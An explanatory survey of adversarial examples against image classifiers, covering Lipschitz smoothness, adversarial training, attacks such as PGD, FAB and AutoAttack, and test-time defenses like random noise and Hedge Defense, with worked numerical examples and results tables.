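# Defending Against Adversarial Examples by Exploiting the Local Smoothness of Classifier Outputs

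## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and local smoothness

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning classifier gives a wrong answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on robust networks, traces the subject to two independent discoveries. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade trained support vector machines and neural networks, and Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". Many defenses followed, and stronger attacks broke most of them. Adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on attacked inputs, has lasted best.

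A smaller family of defenses leaves the trained classifier unchanged and modifies the input just before classification to try to undo the attacker's change. These defenses rely on the claim that an adversarially trained classifier's output may be smoother, and so more stable, when it is correct than when it is wrong.

### How a small change flips a prediction

A classifier takes an input $x$, here an image written as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and computes one raw score for each of $C$ classes. These scores are the logits, $z_1(x), \dots, z_C(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

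$$f_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_k(x)}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, so only the predicted class has a positive margin, and the rest have negative margins.

The loss of class $c$ is $-\log f_c(x)$. It is zero when the class has probability 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0. For the true class $y$ this is the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that ordinary training pushes down. An attacker pushes it up. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, the paper that introduced Hedge Defense, write the attack as a search for the worst input within a radius $\epsilon_a$ of the original:

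$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon_a}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; -\log f_y(x')$$

The subscript $p$ specifies the norm used to measure the size of a change. Most work on images uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. With this norm, an attack radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

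A made-up example shows why such small steps suffice. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the standard test set CIFAR-10, has 3,072 values. Suppose a classifier has two classes, cat and dog, and both logits are linear in the pixel values. Each value has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 in the cat logit and the opposite weight in the dog logit. The attacker takes an image of a cat and moves every value by 8/255 in whichever direction lowers the cat logit. The cat logit falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, and the dog logit rises by the same amount.

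| | Cat logit | Dog logit | Margin of cat | Probability of cat | Loss of cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Attacked image | 1.04 | 1.96 | −0.93 | 0.28 | 1.26 |

The prediction flips here because 3,072 tiny effects all push it in the same direction, even though no single pixel matters much. Random noise would almost never produce this alignment.

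### Lipschitz constants, and of which output

The Lipschitz constant puts a number on this sensitivity. A function $g$ of the input has global Lipschitz constant $L$ if $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$|g(x) - g(x')| \le L \, \|x - x'\| \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

The local Lipschitz constant asks for the same thing only inside a ball $B(x_0, r)$ of radius $r$ around a point $x_0$:

$$L_r(g; x_0) = \sup_{\substack{x, x' \in B(x_0, r) \\ x \ne x'}} \frac{|g(x) - g(x')|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

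For a differentiable function, the local constant is the largest gradient size in the ball. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the size of a gradient is the sum of the absolute slopes over all pixel values. Each logit in the cat-and-dog example therefore has a constant of 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.72, which is the same everywhere because the logits are linear. In a deep network the slopes vary across inputs, so the global constant can be far larger than the local one around a typical image.

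Margin and Lipschitz constant together give a guarantee. If no logit can change faster than $L$, then under the $\ell_\infty$ norm no margin can shrink faster than $2L$, and the prediction at $x$ cannot change within a radius of

$$\frac{z_{\text{top}}(x) - z_{\text{second}}(x)}{2L}.$$

Brau and colleagues give the general form, in which the factor 2 becomes $\sqrt{2}$ for the $\ell_2$ norm. For the cat image, the radius is 1/61.44, or about 4.1/255, so an attacker limited to 4/255 could not have changed its classification. The guarantee covers only stability, so a classifier that is confidently wrong at $x$ stays wrong throughout the ball.

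Such a clean calculation is rarely possible for deep networks. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) note in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, which makes it impractical for large ones. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers takes little compute, but it usually greatly overestimates the true constant and shrinks the guaranteed radius to almost nothing. Khan and colleagues instead train for smoothness by sampling random noise around the training points, so they describe the resulting robustness as empirical rather than certified. They also point out that a constant function is the smoothest classifier, with $L = 0$, but is useless for prediction. A small Lipschitz constant helps only if the margins do not shrink along with it.

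There is a further complication, and it matters a good deal for the defenses discussed here: $g$ can be any of several outputs. It cannot be the predicted label, because the label jumps at the boundary between two classes and a function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant. That leaves the logit, the probability and the loss of a class, and these can disagree about which of two classes is the smoother one. Differentiating $-\log f_c$ gives

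$$\|\nabla f_c(x)\| = f_c(x) \cdot \|\nabla(-\log f_c(x))\|,$$

so the slope of a probability is the slope of the loss multiplied by the probability itself. Suppose that on an attacked image the wrong class has probability 0.90 and the true class 0.05, and that the loss of the true class is three times as steep as the loss of the wrong one. Measured by loss, the wrong class is the smoother. Measured by probability, it is six times as steep as the true class.

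Adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that quantity varies with the input. The slope of a single logit can therefore change without affecting the classifier's behavior. Margins between logits do not have this problem because the added quantity cancels.

Wu and colleagues' central claim is about the loss. They plot two loss surfaces around one adversarial example and find that the surface for the wrongly predicted class is much steeper than the one for the true class. Measuring logits or probabilities would test a related but different claim.

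### Why adversarial training should flatten the true class

Ordinary training minimizes the loss of the true class at each training point. Adversarial training minimizes the highest loss that an attacker can reach in the ball around each point:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon_a} -\log f_y(x'; \theta) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the training data. Each round of training first attacks the current network, which is the inner maximization, and then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the attacked inputs. The attack finds a point in the ball with high loss, but not necessarily the worst one. The procedure therefore minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues observe, and the finished network comes without a guarantee.

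The link to smoothness follows from the training objective. If training keeps the probability of the true class at 0.8 or more throughout the ball, the loss for that class stays between 0 and 0.22, so it can vary only slightly. Each other class has a probability between 0 and 0.2, so its loss is at least 1.61 and has no upper bound. The objective contains no term that limits how much those losses vary.

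This argument gives a fairly loose reason to expect an asymmetry, because a function confined to a narrow range can still change steeply within it. More seriously, the argument is weakest at the inputs a defender cares about. When an attack succeeds, another class has overtaken the true one, so the true class has a probability of at most one half and a loss of at least 0.69, which is above the low ceiling the argument relies on. Wu and colleagues hold that the protection of the true class extends to the neighborhood of adversarial examples as well as natural ones. The training objective alone does not establish this, so it must be checked with measurements on attacked inputs.

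Adversarial training also takes more computation, because it needs a fresh attack at every training step, and the resulting classifiers do worse on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained models with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar architecture. On clean images, the adversarially trained models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. More than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons used a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one, but the gap was similar, at 7.9 points, when only exact matches were counted.

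### Robust accuracy, and where it stands

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack. In its ideal form it is the probability that the prediction is correct at every point of the ball:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)} \left[ \operatorname{argmax}_c f_c(x') = y \;\text{ for all }\; \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon_a \right]$$

Nobody can check every point around an input for a large network, so researchers run attacks and count the inputs the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower the figure. The bound has often been loose. Khan and colleagues cite Croce and Hein, who in 2020 introduced AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that is now the standard test. On 49 deterministic defenses, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and in eight cases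 the drop exceeded 30 percentage points.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists AutoAttack results next to the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced. A few of its CIFAR-10 entries, at a radius of 8/255 or very close to it, show how the field has changed. The dates are publication dates, and the robust accuracies are the best known estimates as of April 2026.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
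|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defense | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues (2018), adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (2019), a variant with a different loss | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Gowal and colleagues (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2020 model is the strongest starting point in the main experiments of Wu and colleagues, so their results date from a period when the best result was about 66%. Synthetic training images have played a large part since then, and the model at the top of the leaderboard used an additional 300 million of them. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), report a higher accuracy of 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% on clean images, for a large vision transformer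 that they also trained on generated images. They measured this themselves, and the April 2026 leaderboard does not include the model.

The second-ranked entry, MeanSparse, modifies a network after training. It adds an operation to the finished network of Bartoldson and colleagues that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack, the modified network scores 75.28%, an apparent gain of about a point and a half. Evaluators then used BPDA, which computes the attack using a smooth approximation in place of an operation whose gradients are unhelpful. The score fell to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified network. On a second network, MeanSparse seemed to raise the score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but it fell to 68.94% under BPDA.

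For ImageNet, with the smaller radius of 4/255, Bunzel gives 62.12% as the best robust accuracy on RobustBench, with 78.80% on clean images. This result also comes from a MeanSparse model evaluated with AutoAttack, so it calls for some caution given the two CIFAR-10 corrections. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale (2024)* trains on about a billion images and claims an improvement of 11.4 points over the earlier $\ell_\infty$ record, which would put its model near 71%. That result is not on the leaderboard. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so its top entries do not fully reflect later work.

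RobustBench's rankings exclude defenses that compute a second perturbation at test time. RobustBench accepts only classifiers that predict without randomness or an optimization loop, on the grounds that defenses with either feature often just make gradient-based attacks harder without improving robustness much. Hedge Defense has both features, since it starts from random noise and then takes repeated gradient steps.

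When an attack makes an adversarially trained classifier predict the wrong class, that prediction may be less stable than the original, correct one. A second, defensive perturbation may therefore undo the attack. Tests are needed to determine whether this still works when the attacker knows about the defense and plans for it.

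## Producing attacked inputs, and what random noise does to them

The stability of a wrong prediction depends partly on where the attack leaves the image. The classifier usually misclassifies many points within the attack radius, and attack algorithms differ in which one they reach. Some end deep inside the region of the wrong class, while others end just across the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes, and even random noise can then restore the correct prediction.

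### Attacks that keep raising the loss

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the true class's loss once and moves every pixel value by the full attack radius in the direction that raises the loss. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, recount how Kurakin and colleagues replaced this single step with many small ones, and how Madry and colleagues then added a random starting point. The result is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in spite of its name climbs the loss. Each step is

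$$x'_{k} = \Pi\left(x'_{k-1} + \eta \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla \left(-\log f_y(x'_{k-1})\right)\right)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any pixel value that has left the allowed range back to its edge. Wu and colleagues use 20 steps of 4/255 within a radius of 8/255. PGD does not check for success. If the prediction flips at the third step, the other 17 steps go on raising the loss, and the attack returns the last point.

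Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its loss function. The trouble with the loss shows in its gradient:

$$\nabla(-\log f_y) = -(1 - f_y)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{c \neq y} f_c \, \nabla z_c$$

When the classifier is very confident, $1 - f_y$ and all the other probabilities are close to zero, so the gradient almost vanishes. If the true class has logit 5 and the other two classes have logits 4 and 1, $1 - f_y$ is 0.28. Multiplying all three logits by 10 doesn't change the prediction, but it reduces $1 - f_y$ to 0.000045, and with larger factors computer arithmetic rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network on which nearly all gradient entries were zero for this reason. PGD looked ineffective against it until they divided the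 logits by a constant.

The C&W loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, avoids the softmax:

$$-z_y(x') + \max_{c \neq y} z_c(x')$$

This is the margin of the true class with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. It still depends on the scale of the logits, and in the example it goes from −1 to −10. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides it by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, which gives −0.25 in both cases.

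Croce and Hein built Auto-PGD (APGD) to deal with the step size. It starts with steps of twice the attack radius and shortens them as it goes. With a budget of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and it did not halve the step size at that check. After each halving it restarts from the best point so far, and at the end it returns the point with the highest loss.

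On 43 networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, average robust accuracy with the cross-entropy loss was 54.84% under the best standard setting of PGD and 54.00% under APGD. With the DLR loss, it fell to 50.47% and 48.53%. The choice of loss therefore mattered more than the choice between PGD's and APGD's step rules.

An attack can also aim at one wrong class at a time. Sriramanan and colleagues explain that this helps because the gradient at the starting point may lead towards a class whose boundary is outside the radius, while another class's boundary is inside it. The targeted version of APGD, APGD-T, runs once for each target class and keeps the best result. Sriramanan and colleagues seek a similar benefit from a single run. They add the squared distance between the clean and attacked probabilities to the margin loss, and reduce the weight of this term to zero during the attack.

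### Attacks that end at the boundary

Other attacks look for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. DeepFool treats the logits as linear around the current point, estimates where the nearest boundary lies, jumps there, and repeats until the prediction flips. The estimated distance to the boundary with class $c$ is

$$\frac{|z_y(x') - z_c(x')|}{\|\nabla z_y(x') - \nabla z_c(x')\|_q},$$

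with $q = 1$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. DeepFool is fast, but nothing in it keeps the result near the original image. As Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point out, it typically goes further than necessary.

Their own attack, FAB, corrects this. At each step it projects both the current point and the original image onto the estimated boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections, overshooting slightly to cross the boundary. Whenever the new point is misclassified, FAB saves it if it is the closest to the original so far, then moves a tenth of the way back towards the original. At the end, three interpolation steps between the best point and the original move the result even closer to the boundary.

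There were good reasons for this design. A single run of FAB estimates robust accuracy at every radius, while PGD needs a new run for each. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) argues that when attacks with full access to the network almost always succeed, typically only the size of the distortion matters in comparing them. Its attack quickly reaches the boundary, then moves along it to reduce the distortion. Finding a point that would stay misclassified after further disturbance helps with neither goal.

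Square and RayS are slow, so they tend to stop at the first success. They therefore end near the boundary, one query away from a point that the classifier still got right. Both are black-box attacks, which can query the classifier but have no access to its gradients. Square is a random search that uses the predicted probabilities, while RayS uses only the predicted label. Wu and colleagues say these attacks usually need 1,000 to 40,000 queries per image. On one graphics processor, PGD attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in a few seconds, while Square and RayS needed 20 to 30 hours.

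AutoAttack combines several of these methods by running APGD with the cross-entropy loss, targeted APGD with the DLR loss, targeted FAB, and Square with 5,000 queries. The gradient-based attacks take 100 steps per run, and the targeted ones try nine target classes, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

### What noise does to each endpoint

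On the linear cat-and-dog classifier from the previous section, FAB would stop just beyond 4.1/255, where the cat margin reaches zero, while PGD would continue to the full 8/255, where the margin is −0.93.

Adding independent uniform noise of up to 8/255 to each of the 3,072 pixel values changes the margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02, because the individual effects mostly cancel. PGD's endpoint is about 46 standard deviations from the boundary, so the noise will never move it back across. FAB's endpoint has almost an even chance of returning to the correct side.

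Wu and colleagues ran this test on real networks. They computed nine attacks on the static models at a radius of 8/255, added uniform noise of up to 8/255 to the attacked images, and classified the noisy images. They report results for 25 robust CIFAR-10 networks, but two have identical figures throughout, so the results cover at most 24. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for the adversarially trained TRADES network and an ordinarily trained one.

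| Attack | TRADES | TRADES with noise | Ordinary | Ordinary with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 55.83 | 56.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 55.08 | 56.06 | 0.00 | 1.16 |
| APGD, targeted | 53.09 | 54.22 | 0.00 | 1.16 |
| C&W | 54.47 | 58.65 | 0.00 | 15.97 |
| DeepFool | 58.15 | 65.48 | 0.83 | 74.57 |
| Square | 59.45 | 67.79 | 0.39 | 56.41 |
| FAB | 53.56 | 69.33 | 0.04 | 84.37 |
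| RayS | 59.69 | 71.29 | 0.04 | 79.15 |
| AutoAttack | 53.09 | 54.51 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| Worst case over all attacks | 53.06 | 53.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The noise cost little on clean images: 0.2 points for TRADES and 3.5 for the ordinary network.

FAB lowers the accuracy of the TRADES network from 84.92% on clean images to 53.56%, a loss of 31.4 points. Noise recovers 15.8 of those points, or half. It recovers 46% of the loss under RayS, 33% under Square, 27% under DeepFool and less than 1% under PGD. This order largely follows the attacks' stopping rules, and DeepFool's overshooting may explain why noise recovers less of the loss than it does under FAB. C&W fits this pattern less well, because noise recovers 14% of the loss even though nothing in the attack makes it stop at the boundary. Wu and colleagues suggest that optimizing the logits directly makes an attack more successful but its result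 less stable.

A locally flat boundary would also give half, because symmetric noise can carry a point back across a flat surface at most half the time. On all the robust networks Wu and colleagues took from RobustBench, noise recovers between 45% and 60% of FAB's damage, so a nearly flat boundary accounts for most of the effect. On the ordinary network it recovers 89%, so the boundary there cannot be flat on the scale of the noise. The wrong region FAB found is presumably small or sharply curved, so most directions lead out of it.

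Noise works best on the ordinary network, which never had the training that is supposed to flatten the true class. Recovery from FAB, Square or RayS is therefore poor evidence that the true class is smoother than the wrong one, because these attacks' stopping rules can produce the same recovery without any difference in smoothness. PGD's endpoints test the smoothness claim better, and noise barely helps on them.

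### Why only the worst case measures the defense

Robust accuracy, as defined earlier, requires a correct answer at every point within the attack radius, so a defense that corrects one wrong point but leaves another has not protected the image. This matters in practice because the attacker chooses the attack. An attacker who learns that noise raises the TRADES network's accuracy under FAB to 69.33% can switch to PGD and lower it to 56.03%.

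Wu and colleagues therefore also count an image as lost if any of the nine attacks succeeds. By this measure, noise changes the TRADES result from 53.06% to 53.02%, which is within the variation between runs. For 22 of the 24 distinct networks, the worst-case result changes by less than half a point. The exceptions are a network by Ding and colleagues, which gains 1.1 points, and one that Wu and colleagues trained, which gains 1.7. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, two networks gain 0.1 points and two gain about 2. Against the same attacks, Hedge Defense raises the TRADES result to 56.21%.

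AutoAttack is an ensemble, but it cannot replace this count. Without noise, AutoAttack and targeted APGD both leave the TRADES network with 53.09% accuracy. With noise, AutoAttack leaves a higher accuracy than targeted APGD, even though targeted APGD is one of its component attacks, and the same happens on the other leading networks. This is probably because an ensemble returns only one attacked image per input. If that image comes from an attack that stops near the decision boundary, noise may undo it even though another attack in the ensemble had found a more stable image.

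The worst-case count is biased somewhat against a random defense if each of the nine attacked images gets its own draw of noise, because the attacker then has nine chances at a draw that makes the attack succeed. The count is also biased in the defense's favor, because all nine are transferred attacks, computed on the static model. An attacker who expected the noise could average gradients over many draws and look for a point that is misclassified under most of them.

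### Pal and Vidal's game between attacker and defender

Wu and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument for noise. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Pal and Vidal (2020) prove that the following game has a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of attack and defense strategies where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone.

There are two classes, and the sign of a function $f$ gives the correct label of every clean input $x$. The attacker adds $a(x)$ and the defender adds $d(x)$, each with $\ell_2$ length at most $\epsilon$, so the classifier receives $x + a(x) + d(x)$. The attacker scores +1 if the label changes and −1 otherwise, and the defender scores the opposite. Each player knows the other's strategy but not the outcome of any random draw.

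Pal and Vidal's analysis depends mainly on two assumptions. They replace $f$ with its linear approximation within $2\epsilon$ of each input, so every boundary is locally flat. They also require the defender to choose a perturbation without looking at the input, either by adding the same vector $v$ to every image or by drawing such a vector at random. They justify this restriction by arguing that real defenders receive an attacked image without its label or its original, and that existing defenses usually treat every input the same way.

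With a flat boundary, the attacker's best move is obvious: go straight towards it by the full $\epsilon$. This is the fast gradient method (FGM), the $\ell_2$ counterpart of FGSM. No shift by the defender changes the direction of the boundary, so FGM is optimal against every defense in the game. Let $t(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the boundary and $n(x)$ the unit vector pointing directly away from it. After the defender's shift the distance is $t(x) + n(x) \cdot v$, and the input survives if this is at least $\epsilon$. The share of inputs that survive is

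$$\phi(v) = \Pr_x\left[\, t(x) + n(x) \cdot v \ge \epsilon \,\right],$$

and the defender's best choice is any vector $v^*$ that maximizes it. Robust accuracy at equilibrium is $\phi(v^*)$.

Two inputs on a line show what such a shift can achieve. The boundary is at 0, a positive example is at $0.8\epsilon$, and a negative one is at $-1.5\epsilon$, so the attacker can flip only the positive example. If the defender adds $0.3\epsilon$ to both inputs, their distances from the boundary become $1.1\epsilon$ and $1.2\epsilon$, and the attacker can flip neither. If the examples were instead at $0.8\epsilon$ and $-0.8\epsilon$, any shift that protected one would move the other closer to the boundary, so the defender could protect at most one. Adding a constant to every input is equivalent to moving the classifier's boundary the other way, so the defense helps when that boundary is off-center.

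Pal and Vidal call their equilibrium defense randomized smoothing, a name that is easy to misread. The defender draws uniformly from the set of best vectors, not from the whole ball of radius $\epsilon$. They note that a single best vector does equally well, so the draw need not be random. Wu and colleagues describe the defense as a uniform draw from all the constant vectors and treat the theorem as support for random noise. But noise drawn from the whole ball yields only the average of $\phi$ over the ball, which cannot exceed the maximum and will usually be lower. Pal and Vidal conclude that the defender should fit the distribution to the classifier.

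Finding $v^*$ exactly would require the full data distribution, so Pal and Vidal approximate it from a sample. They bound the expected error in estimating $\phi$ from $n$ examples with $m$ input values each by $4\sqrt{m \log n / n}$. For two classes of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, $m$ is 784 pixels and $n$ is roughly 12,000 training images, which makes the bound about 3. The bound gives no information here, because an error in a proportion cannot exceed 1.

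The experiments used small networks on pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. Averaged over all 45 pairs of MNIST digits, the defense raised accuracy under FGM from 53.3% to 71.2%. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised accuracy from 47.4% to 67.4%. These figures are for the linearized networks, for which the theorem holds by construction.

Pal and Vidal also report accuracy on the actual network for one pair, the digits 0 and 1:

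| Attack | Linearized, no defense | Linearized, defended | Actual network, no defense | Actual network, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 48.3% | 94.5% | 63.0% | 95.6% |
| PGD | 85.6% | 99.1% | 47.7% | 75.1% |

FGM is the stronger attack on the linearized network, as the theorem implies, but PGD is stronger by a wide margin on the actual network. The linear approximation therefore fails at the attack radius Pal and Vidal used, even for a task this easy. The PGD result for the defended network also overstates its robustness, because they computed the attack on the undefended network and added $v^*$ afterwards. This makes no difference in the linear game, but against a real network an attacker who knows $v^*$ can run PGD on the shifted classifier.

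The equilibrium shows only that a well-chosen constant shift is the best available defense if boundaries are flat and the defender must act without seeing the attacked image. It doesn't support using uniform noise on a deep network, and it doesn't cover Hedge Defense, which computes a separate perturbation for each attacked image after seeing it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that difference and consider the restriction to constant vectors too strict.

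### Earlier defenses that preprocess the image

Wu and colleagues also discuss two older attempts to disrupt an attack before classification. Guo and colleagues (2018) reduced the number of color levels, applied JPEG compression, smoothed the image by minimizing its total variation, or rebuilt it from small patches. Xie and colleagues (2018) randomly resized and padded each image, hoping that no single perturbation would work for every outcome. They tested attacks on the original classifier, one fixed resizing pattern, and a small set of such patterns.

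Athalye and colleagues broke both defenses in the same year. They broke the image transformations with BPDA, the smooth-approximation technique that later lowered the scores of the MeanSparse models. They broke random resizing by optimizing the attack over the whole distribution of resizings, which the small set of fixed patterns had not represented.

Wu and colleagues argue that plain noise is less vulnerable to tailored attacks than random resizing and padding, because it is so primitive that it leaves an attacker little to optimize. Their own worst-case figures suggest a simpler explanation, which is that noise adds almost nothing to robust accuracy on most networks, so a tailored attack can't undo much.

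## Measuring how smooth the true and the wrong class are

Random noise barely changes the result of a PGD attack, so a defense that relies on smoothness needs a measurable difference in smoothness between the true class and the wrong one. Measuring this difference requires estimating the local Lipschitz constant separately for each class, and most practical methods give only a lower bound on that constant.

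### Estimating the constant for one class

Let $g_c$ be the output chosen for class $c$, which can be its logit, probability or loss. The estimate that takes the least compute is the size of the gradient of $g_c$ at the image $x_0$. This is a lower bound, because the gradient may be larger elsewhere in the ball.

An estimate of local change based only on the gradient at the image can be far too low. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, study networks trained on one-step FGSM attacks, which can suddenly lose all robustness to multi-step attacks during training. One such network had 78.4% accuracy under FGSM but 0.0% under 50-step PGD. Li and Yu found that the loss surface bends sharply when this collapse occurs, so the gradient at the image no longer predicts the loss elsewhere in the perturbation ball.

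Random sampling covers more of the ball. It draws points $x'$ around $x_0$, divides the change in $g_c$ at each point by the distance from $x_0$, and keeps the largest quotient. This is also a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and usually a poor one in high dimensions. In the earlier linear example, the cat logit has a constant of 30.72. Because the pixel effects mostly cancel, uniform noise of up to 8/255 typically gives a quotient of about 0.3, and the largest of 1,000 draws would be about 1.1.

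Gradient search looks for the largest quotient directly, with steps like those of PGD:

$$\hat{L}_c(x_0) = \max_{x' \in B(x_0, r)} \frac{|g_c(x') - g_c(x_0)|}{\|x' - x_0\|_\infty}$$

On the cat logit, a single step along the sign of the gradient gives exactly 30.72. In a deep network the search can miss the maximum, so the result is again a lower bound. It can also fall short of the local constant because one of its two points is always $x_0$, while the local constant allows any pair in the ball. A short, steep stretch far from $x_0$ is averaged with the flatter stretch before it.

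An upper bound has to hold at every point of the ball, so sampling cannot establish one. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid upper bound, but it doesn't account for cancellation between layers. Suppose one layer copies an input value into two units and the next subtracts one unit from the other. The output is always zero, so its constant is zero, but the product of the layer constants is 2. Li and Yu derive a different upper bound by adding the change that the gradient predicts to the error of that prediction. However, their bound requires the maximum of this sum over the ball, and a search for that maximum can also stop below the true value.

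Proving that the true class is smoother than the wrong one requires an upper bound for the true class that is below a lower bound for the wrong class. Comparing two lower bounds is not enough, because the search may have worked better on one class than on the other.

### How rescaling the logits changes the answer

For example, a network with three classes might give an attacked image a logit of 1.0 for the wrong class, 0.8 for the true class and 0.5 for the third class. If only the wrong class's logit depends on the input near this image, with a gradient of size 30, then the slope of the wrong class's loss is $30(1 - f_w)$ and the slope of the true class's loss is $30 f_w$, where $f_w$ is the probability of the wrong class. We then multiply every logit by 10.

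| | Original logits | Logits times 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits of the wrong, true and third class | 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 | 10, 8, 5 |
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Slope of the wrong class's logit | 30 | 300 |
| Slope of the wrong class's loss | 17.6 | 37.3 |
| Slope of the true class's loss | 12.4 | 262.7 |
| Distance to the boundary with the true class | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

The rescaled network makes the same prediction as the original on every input. But the slope of the wrong class's logit is ten times as large, and the true class's loss, which was the smoother of the two, is now seven times as steep as the wrong class's.

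The reversal happens because the loss of a class flattens as its probability approaches 1. When a network assigns a high probability to the wrong class, the loss for that class is therefore flat, however training affected the loss for the true class. With only two classes, the slope of each loss equals the slope of the margin times the probability of the other class. The wrongly predicted class then always has the flatter loss at the attacked image, which is the opposite of what Wu and colleagues claim for adversarially trained networks. Their claim can hold at the attacked image only if there are three or more classes and the wrong class has a fairly low probability. They cite earlier work finding that attacks usually produce low-confidence predictions, so this condition may often be met on CIFAR-10.

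One can avoid the scale problem by measuring each logit relative to the average of all the logits and comparing two classes by the ratio of their slopes. Multiplying all the logits by a constant or adding the same quantity to each leaves this ratio unchanged. In the example, the wrong class is twice as steep as the true class at both scales.

### Smoothness and robustness across whole networks

Most published measurements cover all classes together. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) studied whether a classifier must give up accuracy to become robust. They first measured how far apart the classes are. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes differs by at most 0.212 in any pixel value, or about 54/255, which is nearly seven times the usual attack radius.

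Yang and colleagues construct a smooth, accurate and robust classifier for classes that are all at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, the classifier computes $f_i(x)$, which is the distance from $x$ to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by $r$. It predicts the class with the smallest value. For an image of class $y$, $f_y$ is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Moving the image by less than $r$ changes each value by less than 1, so $f_y$ remains the smallest.

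The construction needs every possible image of each class, which no training set contains. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that this gap can matter, using a family of two-class tasks that each have a perfectly robust classifier. A learning algorithm can reach 100% clean test accuracy on every task, but any learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family.

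Smoothness is also not necessary for robustness. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives the example of two training points from different classes and a classifier whose output jumps exactly halfway between them. Robustness depends on where the steep part lies, so this classifier is robust at both points even though it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Neither point's predicted class changes until the point has moved half the distance to the other.

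Yang and colleagues then measured the smoothness of trained networks. To estimate it, they used ten steps of gradient search, added up the absolute changes in all the outputs, and averaged the resulting quotient over the test images. Some of their CIFAR-10 results, with an attack radius of 0.031, are below. Gradient regularization penalizes steep gradients at the training images, local linear regularization penalizes curvature around them, and $\beta$ is the weight that TRADES puts on smoothness.

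| Training method | Estimated constant | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.71 | 93.81% | 0.00% |
| Local linear regularization | 94.68 | 91.44% | 22.05% |
| Gradient regularization | 28.53 | 80.74% | 21.32% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.01 | 84.96% | 43.66% |
| Adversarial training | 26.23 | 83.51% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 | 84.46% | 48.58% |

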